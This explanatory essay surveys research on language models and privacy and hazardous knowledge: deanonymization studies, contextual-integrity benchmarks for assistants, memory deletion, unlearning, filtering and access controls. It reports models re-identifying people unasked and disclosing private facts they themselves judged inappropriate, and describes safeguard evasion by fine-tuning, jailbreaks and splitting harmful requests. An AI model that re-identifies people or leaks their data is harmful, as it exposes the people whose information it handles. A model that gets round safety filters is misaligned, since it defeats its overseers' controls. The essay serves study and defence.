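Enough attributes can identify someone, and then everything else in the file becomes information about a named person. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) studied 338 users of the forum Hacker News who had publicly linked their LinkedIn profiles. They removed names, links and other direct identifiers, then gave a model with web search a description of each user based on their posts. The model correctly named 226 of the users (67%), and 90% of the names it gave were right.

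In a larger test, Lermen and colleagues matched 987 LinkedIn profiles against about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. When set so that 99% of its matches were right, their method found 45.1% of the matching accounts, compared with 0.1% for an older statistical method. They acknowledge that these users, who had not hidden their identities, were probably easier to find than people who had tried to.

They conclude that pseudonymous users have lost their "practical obscurity", the protection that paper court files used to have. A determined investigator could always have identified some of these people but might have needed hours, while the model with web search cost one to four dollars per profile.

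A model may also identify someone when nobody asked it to. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave models two tables of ten records each, with one person in both, and asked harmless questions such as whether customers who write reviews spend more. Claude 4.5 linked that person's records in 70–80% of cases, depending on the kind of clue, and GPT-5 in 0–25%. In a separate test with anonymised Netflix data, the models had to find a viewer among 1,000 from two slightly inaccurate film ratings and their dates. GPT-5 succeeded 79.2% of the time and Claude 4.5 53.3%, compared with 56.0% or 60.2% for a classical matching method, depending on its settings.

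In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) tried to separate what models find by searching from what they already know. They generated 822 interviews based on real people with public web pages, removed the names, and asked models to identify the interviewees. The best five of fifteen configurations identified 47–48% of them. Without web search, three models with downloadable weights still identified 15–28%.

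Unlearning could help with that last group, because a model that had never seen any page about an interviewee would have no name to connect to the clues. But a search tool can find the page again, and once the right person appeared in the search results, the models named them 91% of the time. Unlearning does nothing when the manager already knows he is asking about Calder and wants only the diagnosis.

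### The same reasoning makes a diagnosis

One reply is that a model that can't draw conclusions from clues isn't much use. Nissenbaum reports that defenders of data mining appeal to a right to think, reason and do research. Calder's neurologist might describe the same blank spell to a model and ask what could cause it, and Calder might have asked the same thing before she was diagnosed. If the model couldn't make the inference for her manager, it couldn't make it for either of them.

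This is a good argument against removing the ability, but it doesn't show that every use of the ability is acceptable. Nissenbaum cites an article by Jane Yakowitz, who is generally critical of privacy limits on data but would punish researchers, even criminally, for re-identifying people in anonymised datasets. Under her proposal, researchers could still analyse the data but could not legally use it to re-identify people.

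Users of chatbots seem to draw a similar distinction. Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026), in *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, showed 18 regular ChatGPT users what a model could infer from their own chats, and collected ratings of 215 inferences. On a five-point scale, average comfort with the same inferences was 3.75 for the AI platform using them to improve conversations, 2.58 for advertisers using them, and 2.34 for outside tools using them to act for the user. Still, 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one inference in itself. The study is also weak evidence of how people feel when an employer does the inferring, because the group was small and looked only at their own data.

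Ko and colleagues measured how forbidding an inference affects a model's performance. They instructed models not to link records to individuals and scored how well the models completed their tasks, with 1 as the maximum. When the user asked for a particular person's record, Claude 4.5's success at linking fell from 98% to 3%. Its task score also fell, from 0.99 to 0.45, but the user had asked for exactly what the instruction forbade. When the question was harmless, linking fell from 77% to 7% and the task score only from 0.97 to 0.92. GPT-5's task score fell more on harmless questions, from 0.87 to 0.77, even though it had rarely linked anyone without the instruction. Forbidding one kind of inference therefore harms performance much less than disabling inference would, at least on tables of ten rows.

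### Controls at the moment of inference

Wen and Li compared several protections on 143 interviews whose subjects at least one model had identified. These are averages over twelve configurations:

| Protection | Interviewees identified |
|---|---|
| None | 75.1% |
| Names, places and similar details masked | 62.0% |
| Distinctive passages redacted | 35.1% |
| True details replaced with false ones | 34.2% |
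| Model instructed not to identify anyone | 21.6% |

The middle three change the text before a model reads it, which nobody will do to the manager's prompt on Calder's behalf. Someone who publishes interviews can do it, though false details may make the interviews useless for research.

The instruction applies while the model is working, and it had the largest average effect, but results varied widely between models. Two configurations identified nobody, while Llama 4 Maverick identified slightly more people with the instruction than without it. Withholding the name was often not enough. In 37% of the cases where a model withheld it, the name had already appeared in the model's searches. In 58%, the answer still gave a detailed description that a reader could put into a search engine, sometimes including the person's job and institution.

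A company that runs the search tool can therefore do more to protect people by checking queries and results as well as answers, and by stopping a search when it starts to single someone out. Lermen and colleagues doubt that providers can reliably detect attempts to identify people, because the work can consist of summarising, searching and ranking, which all look innocent. Anyone who runs a downloaded model can also leave out the checks.

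A filter could block the answer to the manager's question by blocking any answer that attributes a medical condition to a particular person. Like other general rules, it doesn't require a record of Calder's epilepsy. Bogen and colleagues also think suppression suits such inferences better than deletion. But the filter would also block answers to the neurologist, and the manager could get around it by asking which conditions make people give up driving and avoid night work, then using the correct general answer to infer Calder's condition.

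Deletion becomes useful again if the company writes the inference down. A line such as "probably has epilepsy" in a customer profile is a record that someone can find and erase, and California's privacy regulators treat inferences used to build a profile of a consumer as personal information. But erasing the line doesn't prevent the company's software from making the same inference again if it still has the original chats.

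## Assistants trained to judge who should be told what

A developer can leave Calder's diagnosis in a model and train the model to decide each time whether to share it. This is unreliable for a public chatbot, which can't check who is asking. It is more promising for an assistant that reads Calder's email and writes messages for her. If she asks it to write to her landlord about a leaking roof, the sender, recipient and purpose are all clear, and only the landlord gets the message. The assistant still has to work out that the landlord doesn't need to hear about her epilepsy.

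### From judging a flow to sending the email

One early test of this ability was ConfAIde, which Niloofar Mireshghallah and colleagues released in 2023. Its four tiers range from rating how sensitive a type of information is to summarising a meeting at which people discussed something private. Some items follow a template from Martin and Nissenbaum's surveys, which specifies a type of information, who collects it and for what purpose. In Calder's case, an employer might collect information about epilepsy to plan shifts or to decide on promotions. Only the purpose differs, but most people would probably accept the first more readily. *CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4 inappropriately revealed private information 39% of the time on ConfAIde.

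PrivacyLens, from 2024, tests what an assistant does as well as what it judges appropriate. In each of its 493 scenarios, the model sees a user's details and a record of what it has already looked up, then takes a final action such as sending a message. Models that correctly identified disclosures as inappropriate often made them anyway when carrying out a user's instructions. Calder's assistant might therefore answer correctly that a landlord shouldn't learn about her epilepsy, then mention it in the email about the roof.

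### Rewarding the right disclosures

To close that gap, Lan et al. (2025), in *Contextual Integrity in LLMs via Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning*, used reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to each prompt, a formula scores them, and training makes the better ones more likely. A dissertation with a chapter on the method, *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026), explains how GPT-4 produced the training data:

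1. The researchers combined a type of message, a domain such as health care or hospitality, and one of three transmission principles: confidentiality, proportionality or consent.
2. GPT-4 turned each combination into an outline with a task, a sender, a recipient and a subject. It also listed the types of information that the task required and those that the principle ruled out.
3. GPT-4 filled in names and details, mixed the two kinds of information together without labels, and picked keywords by which a program could recognise each item.

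This gave 729 examples, of which 590 were for training. Let $A$ be the required keywords in an example and $D$ the restricted ones. If the model's message contains the subsets $A_{\text{present}}$ and $D_{\text{present}}$, its reward is

$$R = \frac{|A_{\text{present}}|}{|A|} - \frac{|D_{\text{present}}|}{|D|}.$$

The model also has to reason about each piece of information before it writes the message, and gets −1 if it ignores the required format.

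Suppose Calder's assistant is booking a restaurant. It needs to give her name, the date, the time and the number of guests, and should leave out her salary and her epilepsy. A message with three of the four required items and one of the two restricted ones scores 0.75 − 0.5 = 0.25. An empty message scores 0, and so does one that includes everything. A content-only rule about epilepsy wouldn't do well either, because epilepsy would be a required item in a message to her neurologist.

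The table shows how four models did before and after training. The first two columns give the percentage of messages in the researchers' own test that included everything required and nothing restricted. The other columns give the percentage of helpful answers on PrivacyLens that leaked something.

| Model | Fully correct, before | Fully correct, after | Leaks, before | Leaks, with a reasoning prompt only | Leaks, after training |
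|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 24.5 | 73.4 | 52.1 | 46.6 | 29.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38.1 | 62.5 | 38.9 | 31.5 | 29.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 29.7 | 48.4 | 52.4 | 45.7 | 33.9 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 37.5 | 50.0 | 51.2 | 44.4 | 34.4 |

The improvement on PrivacyLens is more impressive because its scenarios are much longer than the training examples and involve detailed tool use. The models' average helpfulness hardly changed. But about three in ten of their helpful answers still leaked something.

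The dissertation describes the reward as "simple and auditable but coarse". If the restricted keyword is "epilepsy", a message that mentions Calder's seizures loses no points.

### How recent models compare

Tamber, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *PrivacyAlign*, count omissions as well as leaks. They call a response clean if it neither leaks sensitive information nor leaves out something the task needs. In June 2026 they reported results for several commercial models on 200 scenarios, first with an ordinary prompt and then with one that stressed privacy. These are percentages of responses:

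| Model | Leaks | Omits | Clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 23.3 → 14.5 | 18.3 → 17.5 | 63.2 → 70.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 34.1 → 22.8 | 10.8 → 16.5 | 57.9 → 64.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 41.4 → 30.3 | 36.1 → 32.6 | 37.3 → 47.9 |

GPT-5.5, the best model tested, still leaked in about one scenario in seven. It probably leaks less often in everyday use, because the researchers kept only scenarios in which other models had already leaked. For the same reason, comparing this rate with GPT-4's 39% on ConfAIde would be a poor way to measure progress.

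Tamber and colleagues also tried Lan's reward on newer models. It cut Qwen3-8B's leak rate from 74.6% to 42.9% but raised its omission rate from 41.2% to 54.2%, so the model had partly learned to say less. Their own reward uses a second model as a judge, which reads what people wrote about two sample responses to a task and then compares new responses to the same task. With this reward, Qwen3-8B gave clean responses 28.1% of the time, compared with 25.7% under Lan's reward and 13.3% before training. The advantage was larger for a small Nemotron model, with 32.6% under their reward and 21.9% under Lan's, but neither model came close to GPT-5.5.

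Some of these errors may occur because the descriptions given to models leave out context. *Privacy Reasoning in Ambiguous Contexts* (Yi, Suciu and colleagues, 2025) identifies ambiguous context as a crucial barrier to good privacy judgements and finds that models do better when a framework fills in the missing details. This fits Nissenbaum's view that people should specify all five parameters before judging an information flow.

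### An assistant that remembers

Many chatbots now store facts from earlier conversations and add them to later prompts, so a chatbot that learned of Calder's epilepsy when she asked about a new drug could mention it in an email to her landlord. *Beyond Disclosure* argues that to prevent such contextual migration, an assistant should store the context in which a user shared a fact and check whether each later use fits it. A system that retrieves memories solely because they seem relevant to the new topic doesn't make this check.

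CIMemories tests this situation with ten invented people. A program gave each one a name, age and address. The researchers then sampled three life events, such as a promotion or a spouse's affair, and nine areas of life, such as health, money and housing, from prepared lists. A language model wrote facts about each event in each area. The average profile has 147 facts. The researchers also wrote 49 tasks by hand, each with a recipient, such as applying to a bank's loan officer for a loan.

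GPT-5 labelled whether each fact belonged in each message. It did this ten times while playing each of three characters, based on Alan Westin's surveys of attitudes to privacy: a "privacy fundamentalist", a pragmatist and someone unconcerned. The researchers kept a label only if all 30 answers agreed. On average, a task had about seven facts that the message should include and 84 that it should not. The remaining 56 or so had no label and didn't count.

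For each fact $a$, let $T_a$ be the tasks in which the assistant should withhold it, and let $A^*$ be all the facts with at least one such task. The assistant writes $n$ messages for each task, and $R(y_{t,i}, a)$ is 1 if the $i$-th message for task $t$ states the fact. The violation score for one person is

$$\text{Violation@}n = \frac{1}{|A^*|}\sum_{a \in A^*}\ \max_{t \in T_a,\ i \le n} R(y_{t,i}, a).$$

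One inappropriate mention is enough to count against a fact, however many times the assistant withheld it. The other score, completeness, is the average share of necessary facts that a message includes. With five messages per task, the results were:

| Model | Violation@5 | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.8% | 44.0% |
| GPT-5 | 25.1% | 56.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44.4% | 59.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.4% | 52.8% |
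| Qwen-3 32B | 69.1% | 57.6% |

GPT-5's score reflects small risks that add up over many messages, as they do over many requests to a chatbot. It does not mean that a quarter of the model's messages leaked something. With one message per task, its violation rate rose from 0.1% after one task to 9.6% after 40. Calder might use an assistant for years, so the cumulative figure matters more to her than the risk in any one email.

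The mistakes included telling a landlord about a suspended nursing licence and telling an emergency room about a withheld bonus of $3,500. More often, models chose the right area of life but shared too much from it. When GPT-5 wrote to a university's financial aid office, it included 81.7% of the necessary financial facts but also leaked 14.3% of the unnecessary ones.

GPT-5 had itself labelled these facts as inappropriate, in all three characters, but then disclosed some of them when writing messages. PrivacyLens had exposed the same gap between judging and acting. Instructions to be careful reduced violations but did not close the gap, and the messages left out more of the information they needed. Reasoning before answering looked more promising. Of two versions of Qwen-3 30B, the one that reasoned had fewer violations, and its messages were about as complete.

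The scores have some weaknesses. A fact counts as revealed only if the message states it in full, so a broad hint about Calder's seizures would not count. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) uses a different benchmark for its main experiments because many of the memories in CIMemories make sense only together and many labels are blank.

Training can reduce these violations. *It Takes Two* (2026) reports results for a small Qwen model on CIMemories after 48 tasks. The original model had a violation score of about 26%, and Lan's method lowered it only to about 21%. A newer training method called SELFCI kept it below 5%. However, a model that shared nothing would also have a low violation score, so a developer would need to look at completeness as well.

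### Asking the assistant to forget

If Calder doesn't trust her assistant's judgement, she can tell it to forget her epilepsy. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (Ohrimenko, 2026) shows that this often doesn't work. When a user asked ChatGPT to forget a fact, the fact came up again in the next exchange. Copilot mentioned a fact that the user had deleted from its "Saved memories", because the fact was still in the chat history. Gemini lets users delete individual prompts, but its replies to those prompts can still contain the information.

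Ohrimenko therefore proposes a definition of deletion that also covers the replies. The user identifies a message or gives a predicate, which is a condition for messages to meet, such as stating that the user has epilepsy. The system deletes the matching messages, everything the model wrote with any of them in its prompt, everything it wrote with any of those replies in its prompt, and so on.

Let $\text{context}(m')$ be the set of messages that the model had in its prompt when it wrote $m'$. The messages that depend on $m$ are

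$$\text{Dep}(m) = \{m\} \cup \bigcup_{m'\,:\,m \in \text{context}(m')} \text{Dep}(m'),$$

and deleting $m$ from the history $H$ leaves $H' = H \setminus \text{Dep}(m)$.

Suppose Calder mentions her epilepsy in message 1, and the assistant acknowledges it in message 2. With message 1 in its prompt, the assistant suggests holidays near a hospital in message 4 and advises against a job with night shifts in message 8. Searching for the word "epilepsy" might find only messages 1 and 2. Ohrimenko's rule also deletes messages 4 and 8, but leaves a recipe in message 6 that the assistant wrote without the diagnosis in its prompt.

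This definition is much easier to apply than unlearning, because the assistant's parameters don't change when Calder talks to it. Her messages are stored as separate records, and the software can track which ones it put into each prompt. It can then use a graph of these connections to trace everything that came from a given message. The standard for success is also easy to obtain, since it is the same model with no memory. Usually it is also clear that Calder should decide, since she wrote the message and it is about her.

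Ohrimenko's system, DeLLM, came close to that standard. In tests with 100 invented users, two small OpenAI models answered every question about the facts correctly before deletion. After DeLLM deleted some of the facts, the models answered 2.5% of the questions about them correctly, compared with 1% and 1.7% for the models without memory. Their answers about the remaining facts stayed perfect. When the researchers instead asked models with ordinary memory to forget facts, the models still answered 96% and 98.5% of the questions about them correctly.

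Even so, DeLLM can miss clues in what users write themselves. If Calder says later that she has given up driving, the graph doesn't connect this to her epilepsy, because it records what the model read, not what Calder had in mind. The system could search more broadly for messages with a similar meaning, but that quickly deletes too much. In one test without the graph, correct answers about facts the user wanted to keep fell from 100% to 25.8% when the search was broad enough to match DeLLM's rate of forgetting.

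Deletion also has drawbacks for the user. Most chatbots include recent messages in every prompt, so under Ohrimenko's rule deleting one message would also delete all the later replies in the chain. DeLLM avoids this by giving the model at most five earlier messages that resemble the new question. On a set of recorded conversations between pairs of people, this reduced accuracy from 84% to 79% for one model and from 76% to 69% for the other, but it improved both models' answers about TOFU's fictional authors, where the messages and the history were longer. Calder would also lose the advice about the job, which she might want to keep. Ohrimenko suggests showing users what the system will delete and asking them to confirm.

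A bigger problem with deleting the memory is that the assistant can no longer use Calder's diagnosis for anything. When she next wants help with a letter to her neurologist, she has to explain her condition again. Deletion removes a fact whatever the context, so it suits facts that she never wants the assistant to use.

Ohrimenko's definition also allows the system to keep the messages and mark them unavailable to the model. In Floridi's terms, this blocks the information without deleting it, so someone who broke into the company's storage could still read it.

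### Harmless training that weakens judgement

An assistant that judges well may judge worse after further training. Companies often fine-tune a general model for a job such as customer support. Goel, Emde and colleagues (2026) found in *Privacy Collapse* that this can badly weaken its judgment about what to share, even if the training data contain no privacy violations.

Their main experiment used 3,000 invented office tasks, each with two equally useful responses. In one, the assistant asked permission before looking through emails, files or logs. In the other, it looked at whatever seemed relevant and used what it found, which the researchers treated as appropriate for a personal assistant. They fine-tuned copies of five OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4.1, and of Llama 3 8B on each type of response.

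The models that had learned to ask permission lost less than 1.5% of their accuracy on the privacy tests. The models that had learned to take information without asking lost an average of 70.2% on PrivacyLens and 15% on CIMemories. GPT-4o-mini lost 98.1% on PrivacyLens. These losses are relative, so a 70.2% loss would reduce a model's accuracy from 90% to about 27%. In the PrivacyLens test, models chose between options, so the results measure their judgement, not how often they would send an inappropriate email.

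Ordinary datasets did less damage, but still a lot:

| Training data | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations about emotional situations | −24.3% | −20.4% |
| The same, with users' demographic details added | −33.3% | −22.1% |
| Customer support | −17.1% | −18.9% |
| Code that prints its internal variables | −20.2% | −18.8% |

Training on school maths problems had almost no effect, so fine-tuning isn't harmful in itself. Goel and colleagues think the harmful datasets teach a model to treat whatever it can see as available for use. That would explain the surprising result for code, since a programmer looking for a bug wants to see every variable. It would be wrong to give a landlord the same access to the facts in a tenant's file.

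A company might not notice the problem, because after training on the emotional conversations or customer support, the models did about as well as before on tests of common sense and of willingness to help with harmful tasks. In Llama 3 8B, the preference for withholding information appeared only in the last layers, and fine-tuning on the office tasks removed it. Most of the unlearning methods that Chen and colleagues tested also acted mainly on the last layers.

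Goel and colleagues removed the 10% of training examples that pushed the model furthest from withholding, which cut GPT-4o-mini's loss on the emotional conversations from 24.3% to 14.9%. They found no significant loss when they put up to 256 examples of eager assistance in the prompt instead of training on them.

A developer can also enforce privacy norms outside the model. *Privacy Conductor* (2026) does this in the system that retrieves documents, and notes that a model trained to reason about contextual integrity still decides for itself what to disclose. If the retrieval system never gives the assistant Calder's medical letters when it is writing to her landlord, later fine-tuning can't make the assistant quote them. But someone then has to write rules for which documents suit which recipients.

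### Norms and their substitutes

Shvartzshnaider and Duddu criticised nine works, all from 2024 or earlier, for measuring something other than appropriate information flow. The nine include ConfAIde and PrivacyLens. Some replace social norms with secrecy or legal compliance. Others use data minimisation, where an assistant should share only what a task requires, or survey respondents' preferences.

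People's preferences can be a poor guide to who should be told what. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu give the example of American doctors, who must report certain diseases even though patients may dislike this. An assistant trained on patients' preferences might learn to conceal a contagious disease from the people trying to contain it.

Shvartzshnaider and Duddu find that ConfAIde leaves out some of the theory's five parameters, and that most of the work they review treats a context as a single task, such as booking a trip, whereas Nissenbaum means a whole sphere of life. None of the nine works applies Thesis 4, the evaluation of the norms themselves. They add that a model's judgment of an information flow can change when researchers reword the question, and that none of the studies checked for this.

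The charge of secrecy is weaker against later work, because Lan's reward, CIMemories and PrivacyAlign all penalise an assistant for leaving out what a recipient needs. The charge of data minimisation still applies. CIMemories counts a fact as one to share only if the task requires it, but it is often appropriate to share facts that the task doesn't require. If Calder writes to an old friend about a dinner, she might want to mention that she has had a difficult month, and CIMemories can't reward an assistant for including this.

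Researchers who build benchmarks could reply that they need only clear cases. No plausible norm entitles emergency room staff to know about a patient's withheld bonus, so an assistant that mentions it to them is wrong whichever theory is right. In a related argument, the dissertation on Lan's method accepts that norms vary, change, and may be hard to encode completely, but holds that an assistant that follows them even partially is more trustworthy than one that doesn't.

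This is a good defence of the benchmarks as tests for gross errors, and Shvartzshnaider and Duddu say that their criticism doesn't make the earlier work obsolete. They mainly want researchers to claim less for it. The defence is less convincing when the labels aren't clear. For example, CIMemories counts telling a landlord about a suspended nursing licence as a violation. But tenants often have to disclose their finances, and a nurse who can't work may struggle to pay the rent. Under Thesis 4, an evaluator would consider the tenant's interests, the landlord's interests and what housing is for. GPT-5's three characters agreed on the answer, but none had to consider the landlord's side.

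A doubtful label also has wider effects in training data than in a benchmark, where it makes a score slightly wrong. Training on it may change how an assistant treats thousands of real landlords and tenants.

### Whose norms do the labels express?

The labels come from very different people and models:

| Dataset | Source of the labels |
|---|---|
| ConfAIde | Survey respondents |
| PrivacyLens | Laws on health, education and finance, with details from crowd workers |
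| Lan's training data | GPT-4 |
| CIMemories | GPT-5, in three characters |
| PrivacyAlign | 599 paid annotators |

Mireshghallah and colleagues justify using GPT-5 by citing earlier findings that models usually agree with people about what is private, or are more cautious. But withholding too much is also an error under contextual integrity. GPT-5's instructions also describe the three characters mostly by how much they trust businesses and governments with personal data, which is a poor guide to what they would tell a doctor or a friend.

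Tamber and colleagues rely on human judgement because they think it helps to define what a privacy violation is. Their annotators agreed about leaks 78.4% of the time, which is 0.56 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Tamber and colleagues suggest that the disagreement may be part of the problem and not just noise. If so, a model trained on the majority's view will sometimes be wrong by the standards of people who disagree with the majority.

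The annotators also saw a scenario only if three language models had all agreed that at least one of the two responses leaked something. The annotators could disagree with those judgments, but they would probably never have seen a case that depended on a norm the models had overlooked altogether.

Averages may be especially unsuitable for someone like Calder, who knows from experience what happens when an employer hears about epilepsy. *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (2026) instead studies how disabled people reason about what conversational assistants should remember and share. It summarises earlier research in which ChatGPT users liked being remembered but felt that it strained their privacy, and did not fully understand what the system stored. Continued use of the memory feature is therefore weak evidence that users accept its norms.

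Court decisions have clearer authority as labels than the judgments of models or annotators. *Privacy Conductor* describes PrivaCI-Bench, a benchmark that takes its labels from real rulings, where a judge has heard both sides. But few people go to court over what their landlord learned from an email, and a ruling shows what the law requires, which may differ from the norm.

The dissertation suggests letting users and organisations add their own rules to the lists of required and restricted information. Calder could then tell her assistant never to mention her epilepsy outside medical conversations. But if her employer provides the assistant, the employer could also decide what it tells her manager.

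## Hazardous biology and hacking knowledge: remove it or restrict who may use it

Contextual integrity is a theory about personal information, and a laboratory method for growing a virus isn't about anyone. The theory therefore applies to hazardous knowledge only by analogy, but the analogy is useful because the same technical answer can help both a vaccine researcher and someone planning an attack. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives two examples. Scientists have to grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it, and they developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, by isolating the parts of snake venom that make blood pressure crash.

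| | A vaccine researcher asks | An attacker asks |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | The chatbot company | The chatbot company |
| Recipient | The researcher | The attacker |
| Subject | Nobody | Nobody |
| Information type | Laboratory method | Laboratory method |
| Transmission principle | On request, for a vaccine | On request, under a false pretext |

This information isn't about any particular person, so nobody can consent to its use or ask a developer to forget it. The people with the most at stake are the future victims of an attack. Nobody can identify them in advance, so developers and governments decide on their behalf. The proof about content-only rules still applies to these two requests.

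### WMDP and what its unlearning method destroyed

In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) released 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry to measure how much a model knows that could help someone build a weapon. (WMDP stands for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy.) Yang and colleagues used a shorter version, with about 1,270 questions on biology, 1,990 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry.

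The questions avoid the most dangerous facts and ask about related ones. The biology questions cover the history of bioweapons, research that makes pathogens more transmissible, and the genetics of viruses. The hacking questions follow the stages of an attack, from studying the target to keeping control of its computers. Li and colleagues removed 122 biology questions as too sensitive to publish and used them as a private check. Models scored about the same on these as on the public questions, both before and after unlearning, so the public test seems to be a reasonable substitute for the private one.

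Li and colleagues mostly targeted knowledge that helps attackers more than defenders. But they also included viral vectors, which gene therapy relies on, because they thought the public would gain little from the details and could do harm with them. That may well be true of the public, but unlearning removes the details for gene therapists too.

Their unlearning method changes a model's activations, the numbers that its layers produce as it reads. Let $M_0(x)$ be the original model's activations in one layer when it reads text $x$, and $M(x)$ those of the model during unlearning. The researchers gave the original model prompts such as "You are a novice at bioterrorism" and "You are an expert at bioterrorism", and subtracted the expert's activations from the novice's. The difference, $h$, points roughly from expertise towards ignorance. Training then minimises

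$$\mathbb{E}_{x \in F}\,\|M(x) - (M_0(x) + c\,h)\|^2 + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x \in R}\,\|M(x) - M_0(x)\|^2,$$

where $F$ is a collection of hazardous text, $R$ is harmless text from Wikipedia, $c$ sets how far to push the activations and $\alpha$ sets how much the harmless text counts. Suppose a layer had only two activations, with values (3, 1), and that $h$ is (−1, 2) and $c$ is 2. On hazardous text, training would push the activations towards (1, 5). On harmless text it would try to keep them where they were.

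Li and colleagues first called this method CUT. RMU, the better-known version, replaces $h$ with a random direction. With CUT, the percentages of correct answers changed as follows, where guessing would score 25%:

| Model | Hazardous biology | Hacking | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | 65.5 → 29.3 | 42.9 → 24.9 | 58.5 → 57.0 |
| Yi 34B | 76.3 → 30.9 | 45.8 → 29.2 | 72.9 → 69.0 |

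The averages in the last column combine uneven losses. Zephyr kept most of its knowledge of college biology and computer science, but its scores in introductory virology and computer security dropped sharply. Li and colleagues had collected harmless biology and security texts to protect such knowledge, but found that the method worked better with unrelated text, because similar text could teach the model the hazardous material again. They didn't try to unlearn chemistry because they weren't sure the benefit would justify the damage.

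A near-random score, such as 29%, may partly reflect a model that can no longer process the question properly. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that always picking the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP's biology questions, and a model that merely lacked the facts might still use clues like this. Such damage would fit the results on TOFU, where after RMU the model produced gibberish in response to questions about the fictitious authors, even when given the answer.

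Yoon and colleagues use WMDP as an example of suppressing a capability whose boundary somebody has to choose, rather than deleting a defined set of data. Li and colleagues would probably accept that description, because they aimed for a method that generalises from a sample of hazardous text to the whole subject. Triantafillou and colleagues reserve the word "unlearning" for roughly that aim.

The effect of unlearning may not last. Li and colleagues attacked the unlearned Yi model with an automated jailbreak for over seven hours and got only gibberish, but they tried just one question from each field. O'Brien and colleagues report that at most a few hundred steps of further training can consistently undo existing safeguards of this kind.

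### Keeping the text out of training

O'Brien and colleagues tried removing the hazardous text before training. They had a language model extract key terms from 24,453 papers in WMDP's biology collection and searched the training data for documents with at least two of those terms. More than 91% of documents had fewer than two and passed. A small classifier could then check the rest and keep harmless ones, such as an ordinary article that mentioned pathogens. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

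They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. The strictest filter skipped the classifier and removed every document flagged by the key terms, which was 8.4% of the main training data. With the answer options hidden, the filtered models did no better than chance on hazardous biology. Filtering did not measurably reduce their general knowledge.

The filtered models also withstood further training on up to 300 million tokens of hazardous biology text, over ten times as much as the best safeguards added after training could resist. Even further training on harmless Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking, an alternative method that scrambles a model's activations much as RMU does, but the same training did not undo the effect of filtering.

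Filtering puts the retraining standard into practice. A filtered model has never seen the removed documents, so its weights cannot retain anything learned from them. The forget set is also definite, although a list of key terms determined what went into it and most of its documents were probably harmless.

The evidence that filtering doesn't damage harmless knowledge is weaker than it looks, because O'Brien and colleagues left virology and medical genetics out of their tests. Those subjects overlap too much with WMDP, but Li and colleagues had found a large loss in virology. Filtering might therefore have left gaps that a medical student would notice but the tests didn't cover.

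The results also may not hold against stronger attacks or in larger models. The most intensive retraining attack took about 17 hours on two Nvidia chips, and a well-funded group could do far more. The models were small, and a much stronger one might infer some of the missing facts from the biology it kept, as a model can infer Calder's diagnosis without having trained on it. Other studies published around the same time used models with fewer than two billion parameters. Several leading developers had said that they filtered harmful text, but none had explained precisely what they removed or how well it worked.

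As Shumailov and colleagues predicted, filtering does not stop a user from putting the knowledge back in the prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues supplied a research abstract containing the answer, the filtered models answered well. With circuit breaking added, the models mostly failed even when given the abstract. Peng and colleagues counted this kind of failure as damage when the text belonged to the user, but here it is the aim. No combination of defences stopped an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the text.

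O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching models false biology, hoping that wrong beliefs would resist correction. It didn't help much, and sometimes the models' scores on the hazardous questions went up.

### Giving everyone a less detailed answer

A developer can also leave the knowledge in the model and control what it outputs. OpenAI's "safe completion" training, introduced with GPT-5 in August 2025, aims to improve on making the model either comply fully or refuse. Training penalises answers that break OpenAI's safety policy, and penalises serious breaches more heavily. Among safe answers, it rewards the most helpful one, which might be a general explanation or a refusal that suggests an alternative. For example, a model asked how laboratories grow a virus might explain why they use living cells but not give a protocol.

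This works well for the many people who want only a general explanation. In terms of contextual integrity, though, it mostly changes the information type. An attacker and a vaccine researcher who ask in the same words get the same cautious answer, even though the researcher needs the protocol.

A model can also consider a user's stated purpose, but Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, points out that the user supplies all the evidence for it. Filters that screen requests and answers have the same problem. They also need to run quickly, so they are often less capable than the model they check, and an attacker may find wording that the model understands but the filter misses.

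Attackers can also divide a harmful project into questions that each look innocent. A system that judges each question by its content must either refuse many harmless questions or answer some that are part of an attack.

### Tying the answer to a verified user

Wybitul proposes checking who the user is. In his example, a user asks which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise. The user could be designing a vaccine or trying to evade one, and the wording of the question doesn't show which.

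Under his scheme, experts divide a field into categories by risk and decide what a user must prove to get answers in each. In biology, the categories might look like this:

| Risk | Example | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Basic knowledge | None |
| Moderate | Protocols for CRISPR gene editing | Proof of identity |
| High | Viral surface proteins | Biosafety certificate |

When the model produces an answer, the system identifies its category and checks the user's credentials. If they are sufficient, the user gets the answer. If not, the system can refuse and show which credential is missing. If the classification is uncertain, the system can release the answer and log it, or review it before release.

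Wybitul considers three ways to match answers to a user's level of access. A company could train a separate model for each level, which would be very secure but expensive to maintain. It could use an external classifier, which is practical now but has the same weaknesses as other filters. His most interesting idea, which nobody has tested, is to store each category of knowledge in its own small module inside the model. When the virology module switched on, the system would check the user's credentials. An attacker who kept the module off to avoid detection would also lose access to the virology knowledge.

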